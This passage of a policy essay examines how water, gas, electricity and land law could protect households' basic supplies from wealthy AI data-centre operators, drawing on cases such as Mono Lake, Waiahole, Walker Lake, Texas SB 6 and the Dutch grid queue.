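A ban costs this family 6,000 dollars a year at first. It costs more if someone needs an operation or the farm fails, because the family cannot raise a large sum by selling the right or borrowing against it. The ban may also be easy to avoid, since an operator could buy a company that owns both the farm and its water.

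Collective consent deals with the problem of the shared canal because the farmers decide together whether to stay or go. New Mexico has let its acequias, the community associations that run traditional irrigation ditches, adopt rules of this kind since 2003. An acequia can refuse a transfer that would harm the ditch or its members. The rules disadvantage a family that needs to leave but cannot persuade the others. A vote also gives no protection if most members want to accept the operator's offer, and descendants have no vote.

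A lease does best in this example because the family can raise the rent as water becomes scarcer, but it would do worse if rents fell. The length of the lease also matters. Since 2023, Congress has let the Colorado River Indian Tribes lease some of their water for use elsewhere in Arizona, for terms of up to 100 years. At a return of 4% and a constant rent, a 100-year lease covers 98% of the value of owning the right forever, so it is close to a sale. A ten-year lease covers only 32%, and each generation can reconsider it several times. But operators would pay less for a short lease because they could lose the water long before a data centre wore out.

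The rules could apply to only part of the family's water. A household that uses 10 cubic metres a month needs 120 a year, a thousandth of this right. If the law banned the sale of 1% of the right, the family would give up about 9,000 of the 900,000 dollars and keep enough water for ten households of descendants to drink and wash with. The descendants could not farm with that amount, so they would still need an income to buy food.

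## How claims lapse or are reopened

A family that refuses every offer for its water right can still lose it. The right can lapse if the family stops using the water or wastes it, and in some states officials and judges can reopen a right that seemed settled.

### Use it or lose it

Under prior appropriation, people keep a right only by continuing to put the water to beneficial use. Nevada's water statute calls beneficial use "the basis, the measure and the limit" of a right. A holder who stops using the water and does not intend to resume has abandoned the right. Forfeiture is stricter, because it follows from disuse for a fixed period whatever the holder intended. In Nevada, a right to groundwater is open to forfeiture after five years in a row without use. (Riparian rights and tribes' reserved rights survive disuse.)

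The duty to use water discourages speculation, but it also penalises saving water. If better irrigation cut water needs by a third for the family with a right to 120,000 cubic metres a year, the family could eventually forfeit 40,000 cubic metres of that right. Those would be worth 300,000 dollars at the price implied by the operator's 900,000-dollar offer for the whole right, so the family would do better to keep flooding its fields. California reduces the problem by counting water saved through conservation as water used. Elsewhere, officials have often not enforced the duty, which Tarlock attributes partly to large dams making shortages less common.

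Forfeiture could do the most harm to people whose work has lost its value. If machine-run farms sell crops for less than it costs the family to grow them, the family may stop irrigating. Under a five-year rule, the family could lose its whole water right after five years without irrigating, and the operator could apply for the water without paying the family anything. The operator's own right would be much safer because its servers run day and night. It could even keep using evaporative cooling where air cooling would work, just to protect its right.

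### Gravel on Nicasio Creek

Using water every year is not always enough to keep the full right to it. In 1926 the California Supreme Court held that riverside landowners could insist on the full flow of a river, even if they used only a small part of it. Californians responded in 1928 by amending their constitution to limit every water right to reasonable use.

*Joslin v. Marin Municipal Water District* (1967) shows how much that amendment changed. Donald Joslin and others owned five acres beside Nicasio Creek, north of San Francisco. They sold the rock, sand and gravel that the creek carried onto their land. In 1961 a public water district finished a dam about a mile upstream, and the gravel stopped coming. The owners said their land had lost $250,000 in value.

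In *Joslin*, the California Supreme Court accepted that the creek's flow benefited the owners, but held that a use must also be reasonable. Reasonableness depends on the circumstances, including the needs of the whole state. California had a strong policy of conserving water and no policy of maintaining the supply of gravel, so the court thought it unreasonable to use a creek for "the amassing of mere sand and gravel." Nobody has a property right in an unreasonable use, so the district owed the owners nothing. In 1938 a lower court had awarded compensation to gravel sellers who lost their supply to a flood-control channel. The Supreme Court pointed out that the flood-control agency in that case had not wanted the water for itself, and disapproved of anything in the earlier decision that conflicted with its own ruling.

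Households benefited in this case because the district wanted the water for a municipal supply. But the test depends on what the state considers important, so a government that considered computing more important than farming could use the same reasoning against a farm.

### If machines use water better

Some versions of the test would favour machines even without a change in policy. *The Reasonable Use Doctrine* (2015) quotes an earlier California ruling that a limited supply should serve "the greatest number of beneficial uses which the supply can yield." Suppose a machine-run farm next to the family's grows the same crops with 80,000 cubic metres of water a year. An official could then use that farm as the standard and call the family's other 40,000 cubic metres waste, even though the family had not changed how it farms.

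The family would be worse off if the law gave water to whoever earned the most money from it. Its farm makes 30,000 dollars a year from 120,000 cubic metres, or 25 cents per cubic metre. An AI operator willing to pay 20 dollars per cubic metre values the water 80 times as highly. The result would be close to that of the auction, except that the family would receive no payment.

A safer test would be whether the user could afford to do the same job with less water. It could require a rich data centre to switch to air cooling without requiring a poor farmer to buy the newest equipment.

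The choice of test matters for current proposals to reform water law. *New Hippos at the Water Hole* (2025) warns that water law is not ready for the demands of technology and energy companies, and that engineers' efforts to save water have received more attention than the legal effects of large users moving to dry places. In *Turning the Tide* (2026), Asim proposes that courts in states that follow prior appropriation make efficient beneficial use, instead of priority by date, the central principle of water law. Courts would also treat openness about water consumption as a critical factor.

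Openness would help under almost any rule, but emphasising efficiency is riskier. It could stop a wasteful data centre from relying on an old right, but a data centre that recirculates its cooling water may use little and earn a great deal from it. Towns and farms with early priority dates would also lose some of the protection those dates now give them. Asim's proposal is therefore better suited to today's data centres than to a future in which AI operators are both the richest and the most efficient users.

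### Mono Lake

Under the public trust doctrine, the state holds certain waters for the public and must keep supervising their use. The doctrine has roots in Roman law, which treated running water and the sea as common to everyone. The leading US case is *Illinois Central Railroad Co. v. Illinois* (1892). The Illinois legislature had given a railway 1,000 acres of lake bed, almost the whole Chicago waterfront, and tried to take it back four years later. The Supreme Court upheld the reversal, ruling that a legislature cannot give away that much public water and prevent later legislatures from protecting it.

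*National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983) applied the public trust doctrine to water rights. In 1940 Los Angeles got a permit to take nearly all the water from four of the five streams that feed Mono Lake, a salt lake east of Yosemite. Residents had objected that the lake would shrink. But the law ranked household use highest, and the officials who granted the permit wrote that "there is apparently nothing that this office can do to prevent it."

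The city took about 57,000 acre-feet a year until 1970, and almost 100,000 a year after it finished a second aqueduct. By 1979 the lake's surface had dropped 43 feet and its area had shrunk from 85 square miles to 60. One of its islands had become a peninsula, so coyotes could walk to the gulls' nests.

The environmental groups that sued argued that the public trust limited all water rights, which would have made most of California's diversions unlawful. Los Angeles argued that its licence let it take the water forever, whatever happened to the lake. The California Supreme Court rejected both positions. It held that the state may approve a diversion even if it harms a lake, because California could not support its population without moving water long distances. But the state must first consider the harm and avoid it where feasible. It must also keep supervising the diversion, and may revise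 a past decision that turns out to be "incorrect in light of current knowledge or inconsistent with current needs."

Therefore, nobody can acquire a permanent right to harm waters protected by the trust. The court said that the city's need for water, its reliance on the permit and the cost of replacing the supply should count in a new decision, but could not prevent that decision from being made. It did not say how much water the lake should get.

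In 1994 the State Water Board amended the city's licences to limit its diversions and set a target lake level of 6,392 feet above sea level, which it expected the lake to reach by 2014. On June 1, 2026, the lake was at 6,382.9 feet, according to the campaign group Mono Lake Committee (2026). That is about 11 feet above its lowest level but 9 feet below the target.

The city's water department, LADWP (2026), says it has cut exports from the area by 85% since the 1994 decision. The Mono Lake Committee reported that climate scientists commissioned by the Board nevertheless found that diversions were the main cause of the low level. The scientists estimated that without the diversions the lake would be about 4 feet higher, but still 5 feet short.

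Los Angeles's water licences require a new hearing if Mono Lake did not reach 6,391 feet by September 2020 (quoted in LADWP 2026). The State Water Board did not tell its staff to prepare for one until March 2026 (State Water Board 2026). The city plans to export the maximum 16,000 acre-feet this year, according to the Mono Lake Committee's forecast.

Public review left the lake with much more water than it would otherwise have had. But the new limits came 15 years after the lawsuit began, and households that lost their water to an AI operator could not wait that long. The trust also worked against household supply in this case, since it protected birds, scenery and recreation at the lake from a city that wanted drinking water.

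### Hawaii's burden of proof

Hawaii's version of the trust also covers household water. For decades, a ditch carried water from streams on the wetter side of Oahu to sugar plantations in the centre of the island. When the plantations closed, the state's water commission returned 6 million gallons a day (about 23 million litres) to the streams, granted permits for other uses, and held back another 5.4 million gallons a day as a buffer for future applicants.

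In *In re Water Use Permit Applications* (2000), known as the Waiahole case, the Hawaii Supreme Court found that the state water commission had in effect approved most of the permits first and left the streams with the remainder. The court said the commission should have worked out what the streams needed before granting permits, even if the science was uncertain. It also rejected the commission's buffer because it reserved water for unknown users while the streams still lacked proper protection.

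The court counted household use, water left in its natural state and the customary rights of Native Hawaiians among the purposes of the trust. It refused to add private economic development, as one party wanted, but agreed that officials should consider its benefits. A company that wants water for private commercial use must therefore justify taking it, against a presumption in favor of public uses. Companies that already have water are not automatically exempt.

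This burden of proof would be useful against AI operators, which could produce far more technical analysis than a small town could answer. If the evidence were unclear, the operator would lose. But the court declined to rank uses absolutely and told the commission to weigh them case by case, so an operator that offered enough jobs or tax revenue might still persuade the commission.

### Walker Lake and settled rights

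Nevada's highest court accepted the public trust doctrine but refused to use it to move water from one user to another. Walker Lake, in western Nevada, lost half its surface area and 72% of its volume between 1882 and 1996, partly because farms upstream took water from the river that feeds it. A federal court had settled the farms' rights in 1936. Mineral County, whose economy had suffered as the lake shrank and its fish disappeared, asked that at least 127,000 acre-feet a year reach the lake.

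In *Mineral County v. Lyon County* (2020), the Nevada Supreme Court held that the public trust applies to all water in the state, including water covered by settled rights. But a state law makes such settlements final and allows changes only within the first three years. The judges thought a dry state needs this certainty because cities, farms and mines rely on it when they invest. They also thought the law protected the public in other ways, since officials must reject harmful applications and holders can lose water they do not use. The law article *Walker Lake and the Public Trust in Nevada's Waters* points out that the court put finality ahead of the trust, even though the trust is older than every water right in Nevada.

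The dissent argued that the county could get help without cancelling anyone's senior right. For example, a court could send more surplus water to the lake in wet years, or require farms to become more efficient and release the water they saved. A restoration programme had already bought about half the water rights the lake needed, but the county said that none of the water had arrived. The dissent also warned that legislators can repeal the statutes the majority relied on to protect the public. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of only the part of the county's claim that sought to reallocate settled rights, and sent the case back to the trial court.

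Cities, counties, tribes and groups representing miners, ranchers and farmers filed briefs in the Nevada case. Most opposed reallocating existing rights, The Nevada Independent reported. Many of them would probably also want settled rights to stay final in an AI economy if they already held secure rights. But the same rule would protect an AI operator that bought a farm's settled right.

### When the state has to pay

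Whether the state owes compensation depends mainly on whether the holder's right ever included what the state is taking away.

| What happens | Does the state pay? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The holder forfeits water through disuse | No | The right lasted only while the holder used the water |
| A court finds the use unreasonable, as in *Joslin* | No | The right never covered unreasonable use |
| The state limits a diversion that harms the public trust, as at Mono Lake | Not for the water, but perhaps for things the holder has built | The holder never had a right to cause the harm |
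| The state takes water from a reasonable use | Yes | The right covered that use |

Montpelier had to pay its mill for the reason given in the last row, which also applies to *United States v. Gerlach Live Stock Co.* (1950). In that case, landowners along the San Joaquin River relied on its yearly floods to irrigate their land. A federal project ended the floods, and the US Supreme Court held that the government had to compensate the landowners. Irrigation was a reasonable use, so their right had survived the 1928 amendment.

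Nevada has not decided whether a state must pay when it uses the public trust to take back a settled right. A federal trial judge had said that it would have to. The Nevada Supreme Court did not decide the question because it did not allow the reallocation. The dissent thought no payment was due for protecting the lake, since the holders' rights had always been subject to the trust.

Taking water back could cost a state much less if the rights to it were always subject to review. Suppose AI operators in the valley hold rights to 400,000 cubic metres a month, and the state wants a quarter of that back for households. If it must pay the market price of 20 dollars per cubic metre, the water costs 2 million dollars a month, or 24 million a year. If the rights were always subject to review, the state might only have to compensate the operators for cooling equipment they could no longer use. If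 that came to 15 million dollars, the state would pay it once, and it would be less than the price of eight months of water.

Industrial farms, some of them owned by Saudi and Emirati dairy companies, have bought tens of thousands of acres of Arizona desert where the law allows almost unlimited groundwater pumping. If the state restricted pumping, the farms might demand compensation. Ayres (2022) argues in *State Water Ownership and the Future of Groundwater Management* that such claims are more likely to succeed if courts decide that the state does not own its groundwater. A state that might need to limit pumping for data centres, or for the power stations that supply them, would do well to settle who owns the groundwater before they are built.

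### Who would use the power to reopen claims

A state with the power to reopen claims could correct an early mistake. If it gave AI operators most of a river in 2030, when few people lived nearby, it could return some of the water to households in 2060. But a reviewing board could also use this power to take water from people. The California court let the state revisit decisions that no longer fit "current needs", and a board that answered to AI operators might decide that computing was the greatest current need.

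| Who holds most of the water | Whose interests the board serves | If rights are open to review | If rights are final |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People's | People keep it | People keep it |
| People | Operators' | People may lose it | People keep it |
| Operators | People's | People may regain it | Operators keep it |
| Operators | Operators' | Operators keep it | Operators keep it |

People who hold water today and doubt that they will control the review board in fifty years should prefer claims that can't be reopened, because a review could take their water away. If operators already hold most of the water, review helps people, since they have little to lose and might gain a great deal.

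The law could, however, treat claims differently. It could let a board increase the household's 10 cubic metres a month but never reduce it, and exempt that amount from forfeiture and efficiency tests. Large commercial rights would stay open to review, and their holders would have to justify them, as in Hawaii. The household protection should depend on how the water is used, so that an operator could not buy a household's right and keep the protection.

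Farms are harder to classify because a family's right to 120,000 cubic metres of water is commercial but may also be its only source of income. The state could allow review of such rights but require compensation for any reasonable use that a review ended. Permit conditions could give a new data centre less protection. Operators would object that nobody will invest 20 billion dollars in a project that might lose its water, and the Nevada court's argument for finality supports them. A guaranteed period before the first review, perhaps as long as the cooling equipment lasts, would answer much of that objection.

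The law would also need to specify what happens if the board does nothing. At Mono Lake, the city could keep diverting water under the old limits after the deadline passed in 2020. If an operator's right shrank automatically on a fixed date unless the board renewed it, delay would no longer favour the operator. But a household's basic claim should continue unchanged even if the board never meets.

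## Priority rules for electricity, gas and land

A household with a secure supply of 10 cubic metres of water a month still needs power, heat and somewhere to live. AI operators compete hardest for electricity and land because a data centre has no substitute for either.

The lessons of water law apply unevenly to electricity, gas and land. Nobody can add much to a river, but people can build more power stations, so the price of electricity should not stay far above the cost of new supply forever, though it could for years. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, expects its summer peak to rise from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 222 by 2036. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026) found that constraints outside the market are slowing the construction of new supply.

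Electricity supply must also match demand every second. If customers draw more than power stations produce, operators have minutes to disconnect some customers before the whole grid fails. In February 2021, the Texas grid came within about five minutes of collapse. Customers have no time to claim priority during a shortage, as a farmer can on a river, so grid operators must decide in advance whose power to cut and install the switches to do it.

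Companies can store gas in summer and sell it in winter, which gives officials days or weeks to respond to a shortage. Land has no seasonal shortages. A field can't be moved and has one main use at a time, so a rule that protects it must take effect before someone builds a data centre there.

### Gas for homes in a shortage

Gas shortages closed American schools and factories in the winter of 1976–77. In the Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978, Congress set an order for curtailment, meaning cuts to deliveries when an interstate pipeline is short of gas:

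1. Homes, schools, hospitals, small businesses, and other uses whose loss would endanger life, health or property.
2. Essential farm uses, such as drying crops and making fertiliser.
3. Essential industrial processes.
4. Everything else.

A farm or factory loses its priority if it could practically use another fuel. This resembles the safer test for water, which depends on whether a user could afford to manage another way.

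A data centre with its own gas turbines would almost always come last. A small business qualifies for the first group only if it uses less than 50,000 cubic feet of gas on its busiest day, enough to generate about 0.3 megawatts around the clock. An operator could still argue that cutting off its servers would endanger life.

These provisions remain in the United States Code but matter less now. Since the early 1990s, interstate pipelines have mostly carried gas that other companies own, and customers choose between firm service and a cheaper interruptible service, which pipelines cut first. Local utilities generally buy firm service for homes. A rich AI operator can buy it too, so priority depends partly on money.

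States have their own priority lists for gas that never crosses state lines. During the 2021 freeze, Texas regulators put homes, hospitals, schools and churches first, and moved the power stations that served them up to second place. Many gas furnaces don't work without electricity, so a household that still has gas may lose its heat in a power cut.

In the European Union, a 2017 regulation requires governments to make gas suppliers plan for "protected customers". These are households and, if a country chooses, small businesses, essential social services and some district heating. The added businesses and services may not account for more than 20% of the country's gas use. Suppliers must be able to serve protected customers through three situations:

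- the coldest week expected in twenty years
- a month of exceptionally high demand, again of a kind expected once in twenty years
- a month in an average winter without the largest piece of gas infrastructure

If a country still cannot supply its households and a few essential services, a connected neighbour may have to cut off supply to its own industry to help, in return for compensation. This obligation applies across national borders, whereas most water preferences apply only within a single state.

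Russia's cuts to gas exports tested the system in 2022. Germany declared the first two of three crisis levels but not the third, which would have allowed the government to ration gas. German households kept their supply but paid much more for it, since protected customers had a claim to gas but not to an affordable price. Across the EU, the average household price rose 46%, from 7.8 euros per 100 kilowatt-hours in the second half of 2021 to 11.4 euros a year later.

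### Disconnecting data centres in Texas

The Texas freeze cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses, and the state counted 246 deaths. Utilities had to disconnect whole circuits at a time, so a house on the same circuit as a hospital kept its power while similar houses a few streets away went without heat for days.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which took effect in June 2025, makes it easier to disconnect large electricity users. If a customer connects directly to the high-voltage grid after 2025, the utility must first install whatever it needs to cut that customer's power when the grid operator, ERCOT, orders forced disconnections. This applies to customers of any size, except critical gas facilities and industrial customers for whom an outage would be dangerous.

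A separate provision covers new sites that use more than 75 megawatts and have backup generators for at least half their demand. ERCOT can order these sites to start their generators or reduce their power use once it has used nearly all the services it can buy on the market. It may set the trigger for these orders at a point before an official emergency begins. The law also creates a voluntary service that pays large customers to use less power when given at least 24 hours' notice.

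The statute gives officials the means to cut power to data centres before homes, but it does not explicitly require this and leaves much of the order to them. Data centres that connected before 2026 are exempt from the requirement for new switches. Suppose demand is 100 units, supply falls to 80, and data centres use 25. Cutting data centres could cover the whole 20-unit shortage. But if 15 of their 25 units go to older sites that utilities cannot easily switch off, cutting the newer sites could cover only 10 units, and the other 10 must come from somewhere else.

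Data centres that share a connection with an existing power station face stricter terms. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) describes the first contested case, which the state's utility commission decided in July 2026. The owners of a proposed 260-megawatt AI data centre wanted to use power from a 265.5-megawatt wind farm that already supplied a similar data centre. ERCOT wanted both data centres to shut down within 30 minutes in an emergency, without payment. The owners called this double-counting, because it would cut about 525 megawatts of demand to free the output of one wind farm. The commission replied that if only one data centre shut down, the other would use the wind power and none would reach the grid.

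The owners also warned that sudden shutdowns could damage servers and lose data. The commission treated this as a business risk they had accepted in return for a faster connection. The conditions bind anyone who later buys the data centre, which closes a loophole open to buyers of old water rights. However, the owners must ask for a review of the conditions within three to five years, and the commission could then relax them.

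The wider site is also getting 933 megawatts of gas turbines that are not connected to the grid. ERCOT cannot help households by disconnecting a data centre that makes all its own electricity. But the turbines burn gas that homes and ordinary power stations may need in a freeze, so Texas would have to coordinate its electricity rules with its gas list to protect people from competition for both electricity and gas.

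### The queue for a connection

Dutch grid operators traditionally connected customers in the order they applied, which is a form of seniority. In 2022 the responsible minister told parliament that operators were not allowed to rank projects by social purpose because they had to treat applicants equally.

As the Dutch grid filled up, a long queue formed. In September 2025, 14,044 requests to draw power from regional grids were waiting, for a total of 9,131 megawatts, according to Netbeheer Nederland's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2025). TenneT, which runs the national high-voltage grid, had only 212 requests, but they totalled 38,000 megawatts, making the average one about 275 times as large as the average regional request. One early application from a data centre or factory could hold up hundreds of shops and schools that depend on the same high-voltage substation.

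The Dutch regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), introduced a ranking by social purpose in 2024. Fourteen companies and trade associations appealed. They accepted that some projects should go first, but each wanted its own kind included. In March 2025 the country's highest court for such cases ruled that ACM could set priorities but had to justify them better, according to ACM's *Response to CBb ruling* (2025). Loyens & Loeff, a law firm that acted for one of the parties, reported that the judges found the decision carelessly prepared. The court gave ACM until January 2026 to produce a new one.

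Under the new ranking, a project qualifies if going without power would seriously threaten national security, key public services or the functioning of society. It must also serve a major public interest and have no realistic alternative elsewhere in the EU. ACM puts the projects that qualify into three groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Projects that free up capacity | A battery that takes load off the grid at busy times |
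| Security | Hospitals, police, defence, emergency communications |
| Basic needs | Housing, schools, public transport, telecommunications |

ACM's list of purposes does not include ordinary data centres. The test of alternatives probably works against them, because much computing, unlike the work of a local school, can be done in another country. The data-centre company Equinix (2025) objected that the draft ignored the social value of data centres, especially those that serve the government. ACM received 106 responses to the draft and added some purposes, but warned that the list would stop working if it became too broad.

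Grid operators used to reserve capacity for future small users, so a new house could often connect while a hospital waited. ACM objected that this reserve was based on the size of the connection, not on social value, and let it continue only until July 2026. Housing now relies on its place in the ranking. Councils seem to have hurried to issue permits before the deadline. Nieuws.nl's *Veel meer bouwvergunningen in aanloop naar regels netcongestie* (2026) reports far more building permits in the second quarter of 2026, possibly because of the new rules.

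The ranking applies only to new or larger connections. A data centre that connected in 2015 keeps its capacity, even if a nearby school has to wait until 2033. Arizona's list of preferred water uses has the same limit.

Dutch courts have so far refused to order grid connections for data centres. Goodman, an Australian developer, applied in 2021 for a 70-megawatt connection near Amsterdam and signed a preliminary agreement in 2023. According to W.Media's *Goodman reviews Dutch court decision blocking grid connection* (2026), Goodman had made advance payments, and the grid operator TenneT was still indicating in late 2025 that the connection would go ahead. TenneT then said that the grid was full. Goodman asked a court to order the connection, with a penalty of €500,000 for each day of delay.

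The court refused Goodman's claim in April 2026 because there was no final contract and it thought a professional developer should have known that the connection might not happen. Van Veen, Maslyka and Cath, whose organisations supported TenneT in the appeal, report in *What a Dutch Lawsuit Reveals About Challenging Data Center Secrecy in Europe* (2026) that the court also gave more weight to keeping the grid working than to Goodman's financial interest. Goodman has since dropped the appeal, according to Drimble's *Datacenter geeft strijd tegen Tennet op, voorlopig geen stroomaansluiting* (2026). In another case, the court that had rejected ACM's first ranking ruled that a data centre in Almere had no right to extra capacity, according to Telecompaper's *NorthC loses appeal over extra power capacity in Almere*.

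Neither case took power away from a data centre that was already using it. That would be a much harder test.

### Governments that want data centres sooner

Other policies instead help data centres expand. Since 2025 Britain has offered data centres in designated AI Growth Zones faster access to the grid. The Dutch government supports an EU plan to triple data-centre capacity, though Monterie (2026), in *Kabinet blijft vaag over uitbreiding datacenters in Nederland*, found it vague about the country's own contribution. According to Monterie (2026), in *Kabinet grijpt in met crisiswetgeving om vol stroomnet sneller uit te breiden*, the government also announced emergency legislation in September to expand the grid faster, which would bring the construction of new data centres closer. A larger grid also helps the schools and homes waiting for a connection, so expansion does not favour data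 centres in the way that Britain's faster access does.

Texas has tried to encourage data centres while screening out projects that may never be built. Walton (2026) reported in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* that by June 2026 the queue of large users waiting to connect to the grid had reached 438 gigawatts, almost 90% of it for data centres. That is about five times the most power the state's grid has ever delivered at once. Developers often apply in several places for one project, so Senate Bill 6 makes them disclose similar requests in Texas and pay at least 100,000 dollars for a first study.

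In August the governor ordered an audit of the data centres in the queue, which delayed the first group of studies. In September the commission adopted softer connection rules than it had proposed in March. It dropped a non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to start using power, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026). A low fee lets rich firms cheaply hold places they may not need. If the queue were ordered by application date alone, a town that applied later would wait behind projects that might never be built.

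### Do data centres raise household bills?

PJM has the clearest evidence, because it pays power stations in advance to be available at peak demand. It buys this capacity at auction, and every seller receives the same price. Suppose PJM needs 100 units and the price is 10 dollars per unit. Data centres then add 10 units of demand, which pushes the price to 20 dollars. The total cost rises from 1,000 dollars to 2,200. Data centres pay 200 dollars of that, and everybody else pays 2,000 for the same capacity that used to cost them 1,000.

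PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates the effect by calculating what each auction would have cost without existing and forecast data centres. Utility Dive reported that data centres accounted for 6.3 billion dollars of the cost of the July 2026 auction and 29.4 billion over four auctions. The first row below follows by subtraction from the monitor's figures for the December 2025 auction, which Utility Dive also reported.

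| Auction | Total cost | Due to data centres | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two before December 2025 | $30.8 billion | $16.6 billion | 54% |
| December 2025 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| July 2026 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

A cap on the auction price kept some of these costs down but did not produce more power stations. PJM's shortfall against its own reserve target grew from about 210 megawatts in one auction to 6,520 megawatts in the next, according to Utility Dive (2026).

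About 6.2 billion of the 6.5 billion dollars in the December auction was for data centres that developers had not yet built. Households will have to help pay from June 2027, even if some of those projects never open.

These totals are large partly because PJM serves about 67 million people. Utility Dive (2026) reported that the monitor put the cost at $10.48 per megawatt-hour for January through July 2026, or 9% of the wholesale price. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $105 more if its supplier passed on exactly that amount. At a retail price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, this is about 5% of its bill. Actual effects vary by state, utility and customer (Southern Maryland News Net, *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs Across Maryland*, 2026). For example, a utility with its own power stations may need to buy little at the auction price.

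Wholesale power cost 50.3% more per unit in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier (Monitoring Analytics, 2026). Based on its figures, about three-fifths of the increase came from the price of energy itself and only about a third from capacity. The monitor adds that data centres did not cause all of the rise in capacity costs. However, its 9% estimate leaves out whatever data centres added to the price of energy and the cost of power lines, so their full effect could be larger.

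A more reassuring 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that electricity prices tended to rise less in American states where electricity use grew more between 2019 and 2024. Growth can lower bills by spreading the cost of the grid over more customers. Suppose a grid costs 100 dollars a year and delivers 100 units, so customers pay 1 dollar per unit for it. A data centre then adds 25 units of demand. If connecting it adds 10 dollars a year to the grid's cost, the charge falls to 88 cents per unit, but if it adds 50 dollars, the charge rises to 1.20 dollars.

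The two findings are compatible. Most of the state comparison covers years when many grids had spare capacity, and it ends before the higher PJM capacity prices took effect in June 2025. The monitor studied a region that was running short of power stations. Its method also does not account for the possibility that owners would have closed more old power stations if data centres had never come. Even so, the evidence that data centres have raised costs in PJM is strong, though it would be a mistake to apply the same figure to a region with spare capacity.

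### Protection from a lasting price rise

Senate Bill 6 could keep a family's heating on during a storm, but it does not help with the family's electricity bills the rest of the year. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year uses about 82 in three days, and protecting that supply during a storm may save lives. But if the price rises by 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the household must pay another $500 a year, and a poor family may turn off the heating because they cannot afford it.

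Making data centres pay for the power they request can prevent part of the increase in household electricity bills. In 2025 Ohio regulators required new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The utility's queue of data centre requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Fewer speculative projects mean fewer unnecessary power lines for households to pay for. But the rule doesn't stop an operator that intends to use the power from bidding up the price.

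A guaranteed quantity at a fixed price would protect people more directly. Germany tried a version of this in 2023, when it capped the price of gas at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour for 80% of a household's usual use and paid the difference. Households paid the full price for the rest, so they still had a reason to save gas. Because the subsidized amount was based on past use, families with large houses received the most.

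Guaranteeing each household the same amount of electricity would avoid that. Suppose the valley guarantees each of its 60,000 households 300 kilowatt-hours a month at 10 cents each, and AI operators push the market price to 50 cents. Covering the 40-cent difference would cost 7.2 million dollars a month. The valley could charge the operators for this or require them to add new power stations, which would also lower the market price.

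### Keeping land from the highest bidder

Land has no emergency rule, because a family cannot give up its house for three days and then get it back. Nearly all land protections therefore guard against a lasting price rise. The most common is zoning. A local government decides which uses to allow on each site, so a developer may not build a data centre in a residential zone, however much it offers for the land.

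Zoning can also keep out homes. In 2016 Auckland, New Zealand, relaxed its rules to allow denser housing on about three-quarters of its residential land. The economists Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy and Peter Phillips estimated that over five years this led to permits for about 21,800 extra homes, roughly 4% of the existing stock. Critics dispute how many of those homes builders would have built anyway. If the estimate is about right, the old zoning protected existing neighbourhoods but made it considerably harder for people to find somewhere to live.

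A rule that excludes only data centres would avoid this drawback and might leave more land for housing, but the town would lose tax revenue. Zoning is also easy to reverse, since an operator only has to persuade a majority of the council. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, stopped approving them automatically in 2025. The county board now votes on each new proposal, so residents can object and operators can make the county an offer.

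In a common American programme for protecting farmland, the state pays a farmer to give up the right to develop the land, and the restriction binds every later owner. Xiangping Liu and Lori Lynch used about fifty years of data on 269 counties in the mid-Atlantic states to compare counties that had preservation programmes with similar counties that did not. They found that the programmes cut the rate of farmland loss by 40% to 55%.

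The price of a development right depends on who else wants the land. Suppose an acre is worth $10,000 as a farm and $30,000 to a housebuilder. The state can buy the development right for about $20,000. If it waits until an AI operator offers $1 million for the acre, as developers have for sites in northern Virginia, the right costs $990,000. Buying early is far cheaper, as it is with a water reserve, but the state may protect many acres that no operator would have wanted. The restriction also keeps out new homes, and the owner can still stop growing food if farming becomes unprofitable.

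Protection does ease the property-tax pressure Duvenaud described, because land that nobody may develop has a lower market value and therefore usually a lower tax bill.

A community land trust is a non-profit organisation that sells a house but keeps the land under it, usually giving the buyer a 99-year lease on the site. The buyer agrees to a limit on the resale price. In Burlington, Vermont, the seller gets back the purchase price plus about a quarter of any increase in value. John Davis and Amy Demetrowitz examined 97 resales there between 1988 and 2002. On average, a household earning 62% of the area's median income could afford the home when the trust first sold it, compared with 57% at resale.

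Suppose a family buys a trust home for 150,000 dollars when its market value is 200,000. AI operators then move in, and the market value rises to 500,000. Under the Burlington formula, the next family pays 225,000. The seller receives 275,000 dollars less than the market value and may be unable to afford a house anywhere else. If wages have collapsed, the next family may not have 225,000. A formula that followed local incomes would keep the home affordable to the buyer, but the seller could lose money.

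Community land trusts house fewer than one in a thousand American households, partly because someone has to pay for the land first. Their property is well protected as long as their rules forbid selling it. Tribal land in the United States had similar protection until Congress removed it in 1887.

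## Whether the rules would hold once people have little economic weight

Congress could open tribal land to sale in 1887 because only federal law protected it, and most of the people living there could not vote. Other priority rules have the same weakness. A legislature can repeal them, a court can narrow them, and officials can fail to enforce them. The most serious objection to relying on such rules is that AI would make all of this more likely:

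1. A priority rule protects people only while a state enforces it.
2. States have protected ordinary people partly because they needed their work, taxes and military service.
3. AI will remove that need.
4. A state that does not need its people will stop protecting them when someone richer wants what they have.

If all four claims are true, people would lose their priority just when they had come to depend on it. Water law gives good evidence for the first claim. New Mexico's State Engineer could disregard priority dates for years, and Los Angeles kept diverting water from Mono Lake after its deadline. The other three claims are less certain.

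### Why states have looked after people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. David Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that life can only get so bad for people who are needed.

AI could weaken each of these protections. A government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies, watch for unrest with automated surveillance, and suppress it with machines that don't refuse orders. People might still vote, but a government would lose less by ignoring them.

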